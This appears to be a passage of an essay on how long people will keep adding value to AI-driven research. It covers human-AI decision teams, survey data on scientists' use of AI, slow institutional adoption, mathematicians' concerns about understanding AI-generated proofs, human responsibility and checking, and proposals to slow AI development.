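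A scientist who makes worse decisions than AI overall can still improve a research project, but only if she is better than AI in the cases where she overrules it. Suppose a project involves 100 decisions, of which AI would get 90 right and she would get 70 right. On ten especially difficult decisions, AI would get only five right, while she would get seven. If she can recognise those ten and makes them herself, the team gets 92 right. If she overrules AI on ten decisions at random, she replaces nine correct choices with seven on average, and the team gets 88. Once AI can get more than seven of the difficult ten right, she should no longer overrule it.

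This is consistent with the meta-analysis of 106 experiments that King cites, in which people helped more where they were already better than AI. It also shows why teams can get worse even when the person does not.

Research differs from chess in ways that could keep people useful for longer. Feedback on research choices is slow, so AI may take longer to overtake people at making them. In chess, two nearly perfect players usually draw, so a small human contribution may not change any results, but in research a slightly better choice of experiment could still produce a discovery.

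However, involving people slows research, which can outweigh the value they add. Suppose that consulting a scientist raises the share of useful studies from 50% to 60% but halves the number of studies. In the time AI alone completes 100 studies, 50 of them useful, the team completes 50, of which 30 are useful. The delay is worthwhile only if each study is slow or expensive. A week of human thought adds little time to a four-year drug trial and might prevent a wasted one. On this reasoning, people would keep adding value for longer in medicine than in computer science.

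After the Riemann proof appeared, the mathematician Steven Strogatz imagined a future with "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The comparison fits the amateur chess players of 2005 well. If AI first outperformed the best unaided scientists in 2035 and research then followed the same course as chess, people would still add something until the early 2050s. But chess is a single game, so it is poor evidence for how long people would keep contributing to research.

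### How scientists use AI now

Most scientists who use AI still use it as an assistant. Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* cites a 2025 survey of researchers worldwide in which 58% used AI tools in their work, up from 37% in 2024. Only 27% thought they had adequate training, and only 22% of the American respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work.

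In the survey of 637 scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 54% of those who save time with AI say they keep at least three-quarters of that time after checking the output. These are the scientists' own estimates, and two of the three organisations behind the survey, Google and Google DeepMind, develop AI. The figures are therefore better evidence of how scientists experience AI than of how much more they discover.

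In a smaller study, *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists wrote a report with an AI assistant and then answered a survey. The reported percentages correspond to 13 respondents. All of them said AI had made the work at least twice as fast, and four said more than ten times. Yet the scientists added most of the final report's content, and none fully trusted the AI. The study doesn't show how much they improved the report, because that would require experts to compare it with one that AI had written alone.

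*Beyond the Desk* (2026) reports interviews with laboratory and field scientists, for most of whom AI was still peripheral. They used it at a computer to plan experiments, analyse data and write, but it had little connection with their daily physical work.

The largest study of AI's effect on science as a whole suggests a different reason to keep people involved, which is that AI may narrow the range of research. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI in six fields from biology to geology. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 covers 41.3 million papers. Compared with scientists who didn't use AI, those who did published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years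 earlier. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

Ambitious scientists with large teams may be more likely to adopt AI, so the career figures don't show that it made anyone three times as productive. The narrowing is small, and most of the papers come from the decades before language models. It may have occurred because AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who use it gather around the same datasets. Similarly, four of the five final studies by Fujimura's agents used satellite summaries.

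If autonomous systems all pursued the same questions, people could add value by pursuing different ones, even if each person were a worse scientist than the AI. A funder could get some of this benefit by giving agents different instructions, though models trained on the same papers may still miss the same things.

### How fast science could reorganise

People might also stay in charge for decades because institutions change slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case for the economy as a whole. They expect AI to transform it over decades, as electricity did. A new AI method first has to become a useful product, then people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change around it. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, because people want evidence that a system is safe. Narayanan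 and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI.

When factories first adopted electricity, many replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, and it took about two more decades to reach half. If AI directed 5% of research in 2035 and spread at that rate, it would direct half in about 2055. If it reached 5% in 2040, it would not direct half until about 2060, outside the thirty-year window.

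Scientists have adopted AI tools much faster than factories adopted electric motors. But using AI to draft code is more like replacing a factory's steam engine with one large motor and keeping the same layout. Letting AI choose the research questions would mean changing how universities hire, how committees award grants and who runs a laboratory. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* argues that science's main bottleneck isn't technological, and cites a 2015 Pew survey in which 69% of scientists said projects expected to yield quick results had too much influence on the direction of research.

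A new organisation could avoid much of this by building an automated laboratory from scratch. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for universities and hospitals than for AI companies or new biotechnology firms. It also gets weaker the earlier capable systems arrive, because it is about how long change takes. If such systems existed in 2030, institutions would have 26 years to adapt.

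### Understanding as an aim of science

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration, which Tao (2026), one of the 25, posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem usually contained new ideas. Mathematicians discussed and simplified these until they could teach them from a textbook, and students developed their skills on related problems. If AI companies announce proofs faster than anyone can absorb them, mathematics gets the answers without the discussion, simplification and training that used to follow.

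James Maynard, another of the 25, said he was "super excited" that somebody had solved the Riemann hypothesis but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times. He noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

If the aim of mathematics is for people to understand it, machines can't take over completely, because nobody can understand a proof on another person's behalf. But this mainly gives people a role as learners, since a student can understand a theorem without having discovered it.

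The medallists would answer that people understand best what they have struggled with. Gowers agrees, and gives an example from his childhood. At about 11 he tried to prove a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no two cubes of positive whole numbers add up to another cube. He looked at the differences between successive cubes, and then at the differences between those:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
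| Cubes | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 | 125 |
| Differences | 7 | 19 | 37 | 61 | |
| Differences again | 12 | 18 | 24 | | |
| And again | 6 | 6 | | | |

Gowers never found the proof, but he discovered that *n*th powers always end in a constant row, equal to 1 × 2 × … × *n*. When he met the subject later at school, he understood it much better for having found it himself. Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers still learned from the problem because he hadn't solved it himself. AI therefore needn't deprive students of this experience. But it may deprive professional mathematicians of the chance to be first, which is a large part of what universities pay and reward them for.

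Gowers didn't sign the declaration, because he thinks mathematicians legitimately disagree about whether solving problems is a means to understanding or the goal that understanding serves. Proofs and Prompts published two other replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish. By 16 September the declaration had more than 7,200 signatures.

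The argument is weaker outside pure mathematics. The Week reports that the mathematician Eugenia Cheng compares the Riemann proof to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, which has nothing to do with mountaineering. But a patient with leukaemia wants a cure by any safe means, and doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing exactly how it works.

Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that practical people should care about understanding too. He considers it inseparable from usefulness, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. An engineer might ask whether a bridge can carry a certain weight without realising that wind is the greater danger. A capable AI could warn her about the wind, as a good human consultant would, but she would then be relying on it to decide what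 matters, with no independent way to notice if it was wrong.

### Who answers for a mistake

Many researchers think a person must be responsible for every result. In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (2026), a survey of software-engineering researchers, one respondent wrote that "the human must make the final decision and take the responsibility". A careless scientist can lose her reputation or her job, and a hospital that harms a patient may have to pay compensation. Nobody can punish an AI system in a comparable way. *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations That Suit Them* (2026), an opinion piece in Truthout, argues that blaming the tools lets companies escape responsibility for their decisions.

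But people can be responsible for research without doing it, as the directors of a drug company are responsible for pills they didn't design. To prevent mistakes, though, the responsible person has to be able to judge the work. If she approves whatever the AI produces, making her responsible only settles whom to blame afterwards. Off the Kuff reports that Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge released a proof he didn't fully understand. Lean could check the logic of that proof, but a doctor who approves an AI-designed treatment has no equivalent check.

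Having people check results properly would limit how much science AI could do. If a system produced 1,000 results a year and each took two working days to check, an institution would need about nine full-time checkers. With three, it could approve about 330 results a year. Requiring these checks would keep science under human control but sacrifice much of the speed that makes autonomous research attractive. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest considering the stakes as well as error rates when deciding where people must stay involved, so a harmless calculation could go through with less checking than a new drug.

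### Rules that would keep science human-led

Existing rules give people some of this control. Leading journals don't allow AI as an author because it can't take responsibility for a paper. In cases brought by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, American and British courts have ruled that a patent requires a human inventor. A company that wants to patent a drug therefore has a financial reason to keep a person involved in inventing it, though that person's contribution may be small. Clinical trials generally need an ethics committee's approval and an investigator who is responsible for the patients.

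Shah proposes that journals inspect an AI system's code and logs, which would reveal invented datasets or experiments that the system ran but didn't report. Mathematicians warn in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* that results announced through press releases or blog posts, often without a paper, are hard to evaluate properly. Universities could also change what they reward. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* that Tao and others want more human-centred training and more demanding oral examinations. Students who have to explain a proof and answer questions about it can't rely on AI to understand it for them.

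Funders could require a person to choose the research question, or they could set aside part of each grant for validation. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validation of AI-generated ideas as the most urgent problem for science funders. Paying for validation is more useful, because it would improve science whether people or AI directed it. If people were required to choose the questions, they might end up approving lists that AI had written.

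These rules would not bind a company that pays for its own research and does not need to publish it. The rules could keep university science human-led while most discoveries moved to private laboratories.

### The calls to slow AI development

Some people want to slow the development of AI itself. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about how fast AI is developing. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explains that mathematicians can see the progress for themselves without relying on AI companies' claims. They have certainly seen it in mathematics, but how dangerous AI will become also depends on how it behaves and what people let it control, and mathematical expertise helps less with those questions.

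The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed on its own only to bringing in the evaluators. In November, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, so the proposal had evidently not slowed the company by then. Christiano's call for a pause goes further than Amodei's proposal.

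A narrower measure would require a person to approve each new line of automated AI research. In the growth model for AI software, progress can accelerate on its own because better software provides more AI researchers. The approval requirement would weaken this feedback, because the number of approvals would depend on how many qualified people a company had. Agents could still work on medicine or physics without approval. The rule would be hard to enforce, because an agent that improves a company's software may also be improving the tools the company uses to train its next model.

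Smith gives reasons for optimism about letting AI research continue. He cites Ekerdt and Wu's estimate that the expansion of American research lowered the average researcher's ability by 37% to 53%, as less talented people joined. AI could add researchers without this decline and help find treatments sooner. If a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, delaying it by three years would mean 300,000 more deaths. That is a serious loss, but the calculation leaves out the danger that a slowdown is meant to reduce. Smith says his optimism assumes that civilisation survives. He adds that a golden age of science could also become one of bioterrorism.

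Gusev and Bernal Neira doubt that a slowdown is possible. They argue that no single company or institution can control how fast agents overtake people in research, because anyone with access to the models can run them. This is true of existing models, but far fewer organisations can afford to train the next generation. An agreement among those organisations and the governments that regulate them could therefore delay superintelligence. The agreement would have to include nearly all of them, since a company that slowed down alone might lose its lead.

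Even a successful agreement wouldn't stop people from using existing models for more and more research, and a three-year pause would cover only a tenth of the period to 2056. The pause would more than double the time left to prepare for someone who expects superintelligence in 2028, but it would matter much less for someone who expects it in 2050, unless governments used the time to set up lasting rules.
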